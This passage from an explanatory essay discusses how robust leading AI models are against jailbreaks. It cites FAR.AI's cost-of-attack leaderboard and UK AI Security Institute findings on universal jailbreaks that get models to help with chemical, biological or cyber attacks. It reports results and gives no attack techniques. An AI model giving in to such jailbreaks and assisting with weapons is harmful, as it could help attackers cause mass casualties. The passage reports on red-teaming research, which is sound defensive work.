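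Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems protect users, but object that their complexity and secrecy prevent outsiders from testing them properly. Outsiders can still measure how much an attack costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably getting each of four leading models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and costs across the four models varied more than a hundredfold. Cost lets researchers compare models without a norm, but the testers may have missed a cheaper attack.

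Such results also support the view that the field is already making progress. Rando and colleagues reply that newer models may be harder to attack on average without being much more secure in the worst case. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has evidence for both sides. Of two models released six months apart, one took the institute's experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request, yet they found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) still described major safety gaps in every leading model the institute had tested. The extra effort will deter many casual attackers, but it is less reassuring if one success could help someone build a biological weapon.
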